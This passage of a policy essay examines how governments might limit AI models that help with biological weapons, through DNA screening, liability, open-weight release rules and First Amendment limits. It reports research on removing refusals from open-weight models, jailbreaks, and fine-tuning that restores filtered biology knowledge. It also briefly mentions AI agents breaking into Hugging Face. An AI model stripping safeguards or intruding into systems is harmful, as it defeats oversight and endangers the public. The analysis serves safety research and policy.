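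The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, which is a serious gap because a terrorist is unlikely to be federally funded. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that the policy covers only new machines, so the many already in use could still be misused, and that there are other ways to alter a pathogen's DNA. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help against natural outbreaks too.

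The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. Senate by Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would extend screening to every company that sells synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to customers in the United States. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and a list of dangerous sequences. Auditors would test suppliers at random by trying to get suspicious orders past them. A court could order a supplier to stop breaking the rules, and a company could owe up to $750,000 in damages. The bill allows quicker checks for universities with good records and exempts clearly harmless products from customer checks.

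A regulator can enforce a requirement to screen DNA orders more easily than a ban on dangerous models, because an order either contains a listed sequence or doesn't. Sequences nobody has seen before are harder to screen, and AI may make them easier to design. NTI therefore wants NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences.

The Senate bill and a House counterpart introduced in August will lapse with the other pending bills in January 2027. American rules would also not cover foreign suppliers unless they sold to American customers. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's suppliers at about 34%. Hopkins thinks many foreign companies could decide to screen anyway for access to the American market.

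### Liability and insurance

Fire insurance shows how a private industry can make dangerous things safer without a ban. Insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and it still writes many of the fire codes that American states and cities adopt as law. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers as a kind of private regulator for this reason. Insurers could similarly charge AI developers more, or refuse to cover them, if they hadn't hired an independent evaluator.

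Insurers can price fire risk from the many fires on record, but they have almost no record of biological attacks to help them estimate how much an AI model adds to the risk. They would also cap their payouts. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion against the 1 in 1,000 risk in the earlier example. Its expected payout is $1 million, while the expected harm to the public is $10 billion. A premium based on that payout would hardly affect a decision to release a model expected to earn $1 billion.

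Responsibility for an attack would also be hard to divide. NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* (2026) points out that one company may supply the model, another the DNA and a third the laboratory, and that none of them sees the whole project. An outbreak can also spread to countries where none of these companies operates, making it unclear whose courts would hear the case and which insurance policy would pay.

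Insurers may prefer not to cover AI risks. According to Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?* (2026), they are drafting exclusions for AI in ordinary business policies, much as they did for cyberattacks about ten years ago. If a law required developers to insure against biological attacks before release, but every insurer excluded them, the law would ban all the models it applied to, including the safe ones. If a few insurers offered cover, they would in effect decide which models the public could use, without the published reasons or right of appeal that a good licensing law would provide.

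### Replacing a ban or adding to it

RAND's researchers argue that no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to develop a weapon, according to Hindustan Times. They recommend combining several, including limits on access to models, screening of the materials an attacker would need, and systems for detecting misuse.

Each layer leaves less harm for the others to prevent. In the invented example, if DNA screening halved the expected harm from a dangerous model, blocking all 13.5 flagged models would lose $34 billion instead of $14 billion. The added chance of a pandemic would have to reach about 1 in 370 before blocking broke even. Good screening weakens the case for a broad ban. A legislator unsure about banning models could sensibly start with screening, because it doesn't depend on an uncertain test for dangerous information in a model.

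Screening can't fully replace a ban because it does nothing to stop chemical or radiological weapons. Liability covers more kinds of attack, but it deters only companies that have money to lose and expect somebody to trace the harm to them. The case for blocking a release is strongest when both controls are weak, as with an open-weight model that gives real help with making a chemical weapon from materials that nobody screens.

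## Open weights and foreign models

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't later withdraw the model, add a filter or watch for misuse. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic could see this because it oversees the closed system Claude runs on, and it banned and reported the accounts. If those people had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer would not have seen what they were doing.

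Users can also remove an open-weight model's refusals. Steph Guerra's team at RAND tested several such models and found that stripping out their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", as she explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026). Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that people have already posted thousands of versions without safeguards on Hugging Face, so many users don't have to remove them themselves.

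Besides testing the released version, evaluators therefore have to assess what the model could do after someone alters it. Few developers seem to do this. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four practices for evaluating open-weight models and checked 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against them. One family met all four, and most met none.

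### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers used the company's best training methods to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker they simulated, who had technical expertise, specialist data and at least $1 million of computing, but lacked the means to build such a model from scratch.

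They first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it did about as well as before on general tests. They then trained it to be better at biology by giving it a web browser, exam-style questions, material from specialists, and laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes for it to find.

The researchers mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests. OpenAI had rated o3, a closed model, below its High threshold. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point in tacit knowledge and did worse on the other three. It also did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. On four tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with web browsing.

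Altering a model can greatly change its test results. The version that OpenAI planned to release scored zero on a set of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer them. After the extra training, it beat the human experts on the same questions.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked before the release whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach the High threshold, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and answered no to the first question. On the second, OpenAI found that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most tests. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may have added a little to the biological abilities of open models.

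The researchers didn't retrain the rival open models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead and therefore the risk of releasing it. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring, because OpenAI didn't say how far o3 was below its High capability threshold. The test also used the training methods of 2025, and attackers will be able to apply better methods to the same weights for years. After gpt-oss was released, Meta and Reflection AI both included it in the baseline they used to argue that their own releases added little.

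### Taking the knowledge out

Retraining would be less of a worry if the model had never learned the dangerous material. Developers can filter that material out of the training text or try to remove the knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning.

OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training text and roughly halved several biology datasets. The halving had little visible effect. OpenAI's o4-mini has similar general ability and was trained on the full datasets, but it did no better at biology than gpt-oss when Wallace and colleagues removed its refusals. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with imaginary biographies suggests why. Their models stored half as much when they saw each fact a tenth as often, so seeing it half as often should matter much less.

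O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered far more aggressively. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, which was filtered for some of the models. Software first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biological terms. A small language model then read the flagged documents and decided which to discard. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strictest version skipped the second step and discarded every flagged document, which removed 8% to 9% of the documents.

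The researchers tested the models on WMDP's biology questions, which they adapted because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the originals right. On the harder of the two adapted versions, the filtered models did no better than chance. They lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the filtered topics. The filtered models withstood all 10,000 steps of this training, while earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred. This is the most encouraging result so far for open weights, but the attack was cheap. Each run took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip per hour, and the attacker that OpenAI imagined could spend 10,000 times as much.

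Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. The researchers prepared 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper doesn't need the model to find it. But a novice might still need the model to explain the paper.

The researchers also tested circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text on a forbidden subject. Unlike filtering, it stopped models from using an abstract that contained the answer. But the effect quickly wore off when the researchers retrained the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons. A company adapting such a model for customer service might restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

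Models with both protections held up better against several kinds of attack, but none withstood retraining combined with supplied text. Training the models on false biology worked no better than filtering alone. All the models tested were small, and a much larger one might be able to infer some of the missing facts from the biology it was trained on.

### What is known about the leading open models

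Guerra said the open-weight models her team at RAND tested were "quite comparable" in ability to frontier models. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Chinese models came first on three of the four tests of biological knowledge in Reflection AI's comparison.

CAISI, the US government's testing body, examined GLM-5.2 three weeks after Z.ai published it. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the model as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models tested. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

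CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were right. It also left the model's built-in refusals in place, and it describes its results as a lower bound because users can remove those refusals. GLM-5.2's high virology score in Reflection AI's tests suggests that many of the answers would be right. Together, these results show that the model knows a lot of virology and is fairly willing to discuss it, but they don't measure uplift.

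Governments had a better opportunity with Kimi K3. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind it, released it as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. A worrying test result in those 11 days might have changed the company's plans. But the joint British and American study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was about hacking.

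Chinese developers have started to set their own limits on releasing models. DeepSeek had no published safety framework when the Future of Life Institute graded it in June. It has since issued one that restricts when it will publish the weights of its most capable models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

### What a national ban would achieve

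Critics argue that a national ban is futile because a foreign developer will soon publish an equally capable model, which attackers can use instead. Estimates of the delay vary. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses an index that combines many tests of ability, and puts the best open models four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model released in April, was about eight months behind. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months.

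These estimates are rough. The newsletter Interconnects criticises both CAISI and Epoch for testing models without the coding tools that developers trained them to use. None of the estimates measures how much a model can help with weapons, where the gap could be shorter. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a test from August 2025 in which gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 points below OpenAI's best closed model on tacit biological knowledge. Models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well.

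The delay also depends on which model the government blocks. If the US had blocked Beam, attackers would have faced almost no delay, because other open models already matched it in biology. If Anthropic wanted to publish the weights of Mythos 5, a ban might keep that level of ability from attackers for four months or more.

The earlier example of a dangerous model shows what such a delay might be worth. That model would bring $4 billion in benefits ($1 billion to its developer and $3 billion to its users) and $10 billion in expected harm. Suppose that both build up evenly over two years. Suppose also that once an equal foreign model appears, users and attackers can switch to it, so the blocked model would do no additional harm. A ban that buys *m* months then prevents this much harm:

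$10 billion × *m* / 24

With a four-month delay, that is about $1.7 billion. The ban also has a cost, which depends on whether the government lifts the ban when the foreign model appears.

| Delay before an equal model appears | Harm prevented | Net gain if the ban then ends | Net gain if the ban continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 8 months | $3.3 billion | $2.0 billion | $1.3 billion |
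| 12 months | $5.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $2.5 billion |

If the ban ends when a comparable foreign model appears, and one appears soon, the ban's harms and benefits shrink in the same proportion. A ban that would be worthwhile without foreign competition is therefore still worthwhile, though it achieves less than its supporters hope. The futility objection is stronger against a ban that continues after the foreign model appears, because the developer loses all its profit from the model while attackers are delayed by only a few months. A sensible law would require officials to review each ban when a comparable model became available elsewhere.

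The table leaves out the cost of running the tests, which doesn't fall when the delay is shorter. It also leaves out what governments could do with the extra time. Four months is long enough to run another eight-week laboratory trial, but not to put most new defences in place. The White House, for example, allowed 11 months for its DNA screening policy to take full effect.

### What could lengthen the delay

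Foreign developers may be close behind partly because they can learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, calls this "theft" and considers it part of the reason for China's rapid progress, according to Just Security, an online legal journal. If he is right, the gap is only four months partly because American companies sell access to their best models. A ban that also covered hosted models would cut off that source, and foreign developers might take longer to catch up, though nobody knows how much longer.

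On 16 October 2026, China proposed controls on its exports of advanced AI technology, including the weights of some leading models. The proposal would cover models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also lists a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the same figure that American legislators use.

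The draft might not slow open releases much, though. It exempts open-source technology that is already public and offers automatic licences for some exports that involve open-source AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that it is unclear what counts as exporting a model. While officials work on the final rules, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, so the government will at least know what is leaving the country.

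Chinese companies are already becoming more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the latest model in its flagship Qwen series without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of recent models. Biology has received less attention, but Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, expects models to become capable of real harm in that field "soon".

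It is unclear whether China will keep publishing open-weight models as freely as it does now. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and stronger control of risks, and argues that the government hasn't decided how to balance them. An American law could rely on Chinese restraint only if the two governments agreed on it.

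### The case for openness

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to ban open weights. They accepted that the risks were "real and distinct", but argued that open models make AI more accessible, let outsiders find flaws, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. Some signatories have a commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips people use to run open models.

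The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to the argument that open models help defenders. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken in, the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged its work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. The argument is weaker in biology, where defences take longer to build, but open models can still help when a closed one refuses a legitimate question, as Joshua Quick found.

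Open weights are useful for safety research too. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could test the safeguards and study the effects of filtering. Outsiders can't do this with a model they reach only through a company's website. Open weights also increase competition. Open models from companies such as DeepSeek cost less than models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a business can run them on its own computers without sending data to anyone.

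It is also unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges. A legislator could hesitate to give up these benefits because of that uncertainty.

A government could keep much of this value without allowing every release. One option is staged release, in which a developer first offers a model as a hosted service and publishes the weights only if neither months of use nor tests of altered versions reveal anything alarming. Researchers would still get the weights, but later. Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3, but it published the weights after 11 days, which is too short to learn much about biological misuse.

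A developer could also publish a model trained on filtered text and keep a more knowledgeable version on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that hosted models could give trusted users access to a separate database of the withheld material. Most businesses don't need a model that knows advanced virology, so they would lose little by using the filtered one. A regulator would still have to test whether the filtering worked and how easily someone could reverse it.

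Foreign models need a different approach, because a national regulator can't stop a company abroad from publishing weights. A law could, however, require any model sold or hosted in the country to pass the same tests, wherever its developer is based. Chinese developers want foreign customers, and Z.ai already sells its models through Amazon's cloud service, so the threat of losing that business might persuade them to test more carefully.

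Such a rule would reach cloud providers and large businesses more easily than a person who downloads a model from a foreign website. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes a similar point about export controls, arguing that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power may be one. The largest open models need several expensive chips to run, and CAISI used cloud servers for GLM-5.2. A government could require cloud companies to verify customers who rent that much hardware, but this would do little about smaller models, which people can run at home.

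## Free speech and other legal limits

If the United States banned a model because of the information it contains, the developer could challenge the ban as a violation of free speech. The First Amendment to the Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and it limits federal agencies and the states as well as Congress. A court would have to decide whether releasing a model is more like publishing a book or selling a machine.

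If releasing a model is like publishing, the ban is a prior restraint, a government order that blocks communication before it happens. Governments more often punish harmful speech afterwards, when a court can examine what someone said and what followed. A prior restraint keeps the public from seeing the material, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the censor was right. Speakers who need a licence may also censor themselves to please the official who grants it.

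For these reasons, American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Two justices wrote that the government had to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Other courts have since used this test.

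### The hydrogen-bomb article

The closest precedent is a decision by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). The Progressive, a political magazine, had asked the Department of Energy to check the accuracy of an article by a freelance writer, Howard Morland, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials replied that much of the article was "restricted data" and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

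The Atomic Energy Act defines restricted data as all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing the nuclear material for them, or on using that material to generate energy, unless officials have declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the act covers it from the moment someone creates it. The act forbids anyone from disclosing it with reason to believe doing so will injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

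The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same facts in public. Judge Warren disagreed. He found concepts in the article that he couldn't find elsewhere, and noted that Morland had needed skill to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones. He wrote that nobody builds a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but that the article could give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He reasoned that wrongly silencing a magazine would be a serious mistake, but one that a later court could correct, while a nuclear war could not be undone. He issued a preliminary injunction, which barred publication of the restricted data while the case continued.

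The magazine asked him to lift the injunction because newer articles had made the secret public, according to a later opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts that other publications then printed the information, the government dropped its case, and The Progressive published the article in November 1979. No higher court ruled on the injunction, so other courts don't have to follow the judge's decision.

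Much of Warren's reasoning could apply to an AI model. He accepted that collecting scattered public facts can create a new danger, which is also a concern with models that shorten the search for information. He thought delay was worthwhile even if other countries would eventually build the bomb, which supports temporarily banning a model that foreign developers will soon match. He also considered the damage immediate, although any country that used the article would still have needed a large industry and a team of scientists. By that reasoning, the government wouldn't have to show that a biological attack was imminent.

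Other judges might not go that far. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis that favours restricting dangerous models, Mark and Scher (2025) point out that the government had direct evidence of what a hydrogen bomb can do. They find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on speculative risks.

For most weapons, the government would also lack a statute like the Atomic Energy Act. A model that explained how to design a nuclear weapon might disclose restricted data under the act, but Congress has passed no equivalent law for biology or chemistry. Warren called the act the most vital difference from the Pentagon Papers case, though he added that he would have granted the injunction without it. The Federation of American Scientists had told him that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA.

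In 1979 the government wanted to remove only some technical passages, and the magazine could have printed the rest. A developer can't cut passages out of a model's weights that way, but it can put filters on a hosted model or train a new model on filtered text. A judge would probably ask why the government hadn't accepted one of those instead of a ban.

### Encryption code

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department classed Snuffle as a munition and told him he needed an export licence for the program, his paper about it, and instructions in English. It later dropped the licence requirement for the paper. In 1996, President Clinton moved encryption licensing to the Commerce Department, whose rules treated putting encryption code online as an export if foreigners could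 download it.

In May 1999, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* that these rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The two judges in the majority held that cryptographers use source code, the text that programmers write, to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code made a computer do, but the majority replied that expression doesn't lose its protection because it also has a practical function. The dissenting judge thought that most people wanted encryption code to protect their messages and had no interest in reading it, so exporting it was closer to conduct than speech.

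The majority also objected to the licensing procedure. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", which the majority considered little better than no limit. Officials had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants who were refused a licence couldn't challenge the decision in court. The majority compared this procedure with the rules the Supreme Court set in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965): a censor may hold back speech only for a short, fixed time, a court must review the decision quickly, and the censor must go to court and prove its case. Judges disagree about whether the censor must go to court under every licensing system.

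The decision is no longer binding. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it that September so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government settled with Bernstein before they ruled, according to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024). But other courts have borrowed its reasoning. In 2001, another appeals court agreed that source code could be speech. It still upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

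The majority's objections to the procedure would matter most for AI. If releasing a model counts as speech, Howard Lutnick's June 2026 letter to Anthropic resembles the rules the judges rejected, because it had no published criteria for lifting the restriction. Lutnick couldn't have avoided the problem by restricting only foreigners, because the judges held that cutting a speaker off from a foreign audience burdens the speaker's own rights. Of the federal proposals, Anthropic's draft fits *Freedman* best, because the government would have to go to a judge first. The FRONTIER Act has firm time limits but would keep developers out of court for up to 45 days.

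The ruling on source code is less useful to a developer because people can read source code but not weights. In a footnote, the judges expressly left open whether the First Amendment covers object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although Mark and Scher say that the court declined to protect it.

### Teaching someone to make a weapon

Federal law already punishes some people who share dangerous information. Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb online, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). Congress eventually responded with a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), which covers explosives as well as chemical, biological and radiological weapons. It forbids anyone to teach how to make or use such a weapon, or to distribute information about doing so, in either of two situations:

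- the person intends others to use the information for a federal crime of violence
- the person gives it to someone, knowing that the recipient intends to use it for such a crime.

An offender can get up to 20 years in prison, and a company can also commit the offence. The statute has no exception for information that is already public.

Free-speech concerns helped delay the statute over three Congresses. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may punish people for advocating crime only if they intend to cause imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. Some later decisions seem to allow more room to punish someone who teaches particular people how to commit a particular crime.

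Because the statute requires intent or knowledge, it would rarely cover the release of a general-purpose model. A developer that publishes weights for millions of people doesn't normally intend an attack or know of a recipient who plans one. The statute might apply to someone who trained a model for a terrorist group, or possibly to a company that knowingly kept helping a customer who had revealed a plot. Even then, prosecutors would punish an act that had already happened, whereas a release ban would stop a developer with no bad intentions.

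### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein argues that weights are mainly instructions for a machine. Even a skilled engineer can't tell what they mean by reading them. He accepts that people can learn from weights, but people can learn from almost anything, including things that aren't speech, such as a padlock. He quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that taking a padlock apart teaches you more about it than reading a description.

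One argument for treating weights as protected speech is that they are a compressed version of the text a model learned from, much of which is speech. Rozenshtein answers that people mostly use weights to run the model, not as a description of anything. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but that it does protect the training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss in readable code.

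Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, looks instead at the developer's choices of training data, model objectives and guardrails, which he regards as editorial decisions. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that social media companies make protected choices when they select and arrange other people's posts. However, *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that Justice Barrett questioned in that case whether the same protection would extend to content decisions made by AI.

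The comparison with a machine is less convincing when the danger is information. In Bernstein's case, the government said it cared only about what the code did, but if it banned a model for explaining how to make a pathogen, it would be objecting to what people could read. An answer about virology also harms nobody until someone acts on it, whereas a model can break into a computer itself. The government may therefore find it easier to defend a ban on models that can hack than a ban on models that give dangerous information. Even Mark and Scher, who compare blocking bioweapon instructions to regulating conduct, accept that the instructions would still be speech.

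### The right to receive information

A ban could also violate users' rights. Rozenshtein points out that the government can't ban a video game just because its object code isn't speech, since people have a right to play the game. He thinks this argument offers little protection for open weights, because most people use AI through hosted services. A ban only on publishing weights wouldn't affect those users, but a ban on any form of release would.

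Courts have hardly begun to decide whether AI output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager who died after using the company's chatbots, a federal judge ruled in May 2025 that the company could assert its users' right to receive the output. But the judge declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. Lyons (2026) reports in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the parties later settled, so the judge never gave a final answer.

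Civil-liberties groups worry about what a government could do if the First Amendment didn't protect AI output. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warned of "almost limitless power" over the information AI systems can give people. The EFF suggested that officials could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. These are good reasons to protect most output, but they don't show that the government must allow every answer. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* notes that the First Amendment doesn't protect incitement, true threats or defamation, whoever or whatever produces them. An accurate answer to a stranger's question about a pathogen doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

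### Which test a court would use

The outcome may depend mostly on how a court describes the ban. The table draws on Mark and Scher for the first four tests.

| How a court might describe the ban | What the government would need | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on publishing particular information | Proof of direct, immediate and irreparable damage | Evidence of uplift is uncertain |
| A licensing system for speech | Clear criteria, quick decisions and court review, with the burden of proof on the government | The criteria may be vague or secret |
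| A restriction based on what the speech is about | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule | Filters or vetted access might be enough |
| A restriction that doesn't depend on content | An important interest and a rule substantially related to it | The ban turns on what the model knows |
| Regulation of a tool | A rational basis | Users may have rights of their own |

Mark and Scher expect a licensing system with good procedures to survive a free-speech challenge. They rely partly on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop an organisation from training designated terrorist groups in law and peaceful dispute resolution, without proving that the groups were about to attack. But that case concerned help for known terrorist groups, and a developer that releases a model to the public isn't working with anyone in particular.

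Preventing a biological attack would almost certainly count as a compelling interest. The government would have more trouble showing that a total ban is narrowly tailored, because it would also block the model's harmless uses. An order that required filters, or that limited access to the model's biological abilities, would have a much better chance of passing that test. For open weights, where filters don't last, the government could argue more convincingly that nothing milder than a ban would work.

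A law that requires developers to publish test results could also face a challenge, because the First Amendment limits when the government can compel people to speak. xAI sued over a California law, AB 2013, that makes developers disclose information about their training data. In March 2026, a judge refused to suspend the law but said xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to LawAI. xAI appealed.

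### Authority and evidence

Even if the First Amendment allowed a ban, an agency would need authority from Congress to impose one. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to have clearly authorised any agency decision of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that licensing AI models would require a new statute.

The customer lawsuit over the June halt could have tested how far existing export laws go. The customer, Legion, which makes software for lawyers, called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports that Legion asked a judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an emergency injunction. Once the halt ended, Legion no longer had an immediate need for an injunction.

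Judges sometimes reject claims that national security is at stake. In August 2026, a judge ruled for Anthropic in its separate dispute with the Pentagon. Calvert (2026) says in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* that the case illustrates the problems with officials making flimsy allegations against a business. A government that blocked a model would have a stronger case in court with test results than with a general warning.

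### Rules that developers can know in advance

The Constitution also guarantees due process, which includes fair notice of what a law forbids and a fair chance to contest a penalty. A court can strike down a law too vague for people to know how to obey it. The Progressive argued that the Atomic Energy Act was too vague, but Warren disagreed. A ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable risk", like the bans in the failed state bills, would be more open to this objection than the Act was.

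Mark and Scher consider due process a minor obstacle to licensing, but they advise lawmakers to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A developer that had met every published condition would then have a stronger claim to a hearing than one that had only applied for a license.

A more precise rule might fix this problem but create another. The clearest standard would list the facts a model must not contain or the questions it must not answer, and publishing that list would show attackers what to look for. The government already keeps its hacking benchmark classified. If it did the same for biology, a developer might not learn that its model was illegal until after building it, and would be unable to see why.

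Secrecy also makes it harder to fight a ban. Erwin Knoll, The Progressive's editor, told MPR (1979) that he had difficulty explaining the case to the public because the injunction stopped him from discussing the article's contents, or even confirming or denying what others had published. Warren offered the two sides a panel of mediators, but its members would have needed security clearance.

An official could keep the test questions secret and still publish most of the standard, including which kinds of weapon the test covers, what skills and resources the imagined attacker has, how evaluators mark the answers and what result blocks a release. The developer's lawyers and scientists could get clearance to see the questions if the model failed, and a judge could examine them in private. This would give developers fair notice, but the public would still have to trust that the questions were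 good.

### The European approach

European law protects free expression too, but has no equally strong presumption against prior restraint. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a restriction must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate public aim and be proportionate, meaning that it goes no further than necessary. The AI Act regulates models largely as products on a common market, as other EU laws regulate machinery or toys. If the European Commission withdrew a model because it helped people make weapons, the developer could invoke its freedom of expression and its freedom to run a business. The EU's courts would probably focus less on whether weights are speech than on whether the evidence justified a withdrawal, or whether filters would have been enough.
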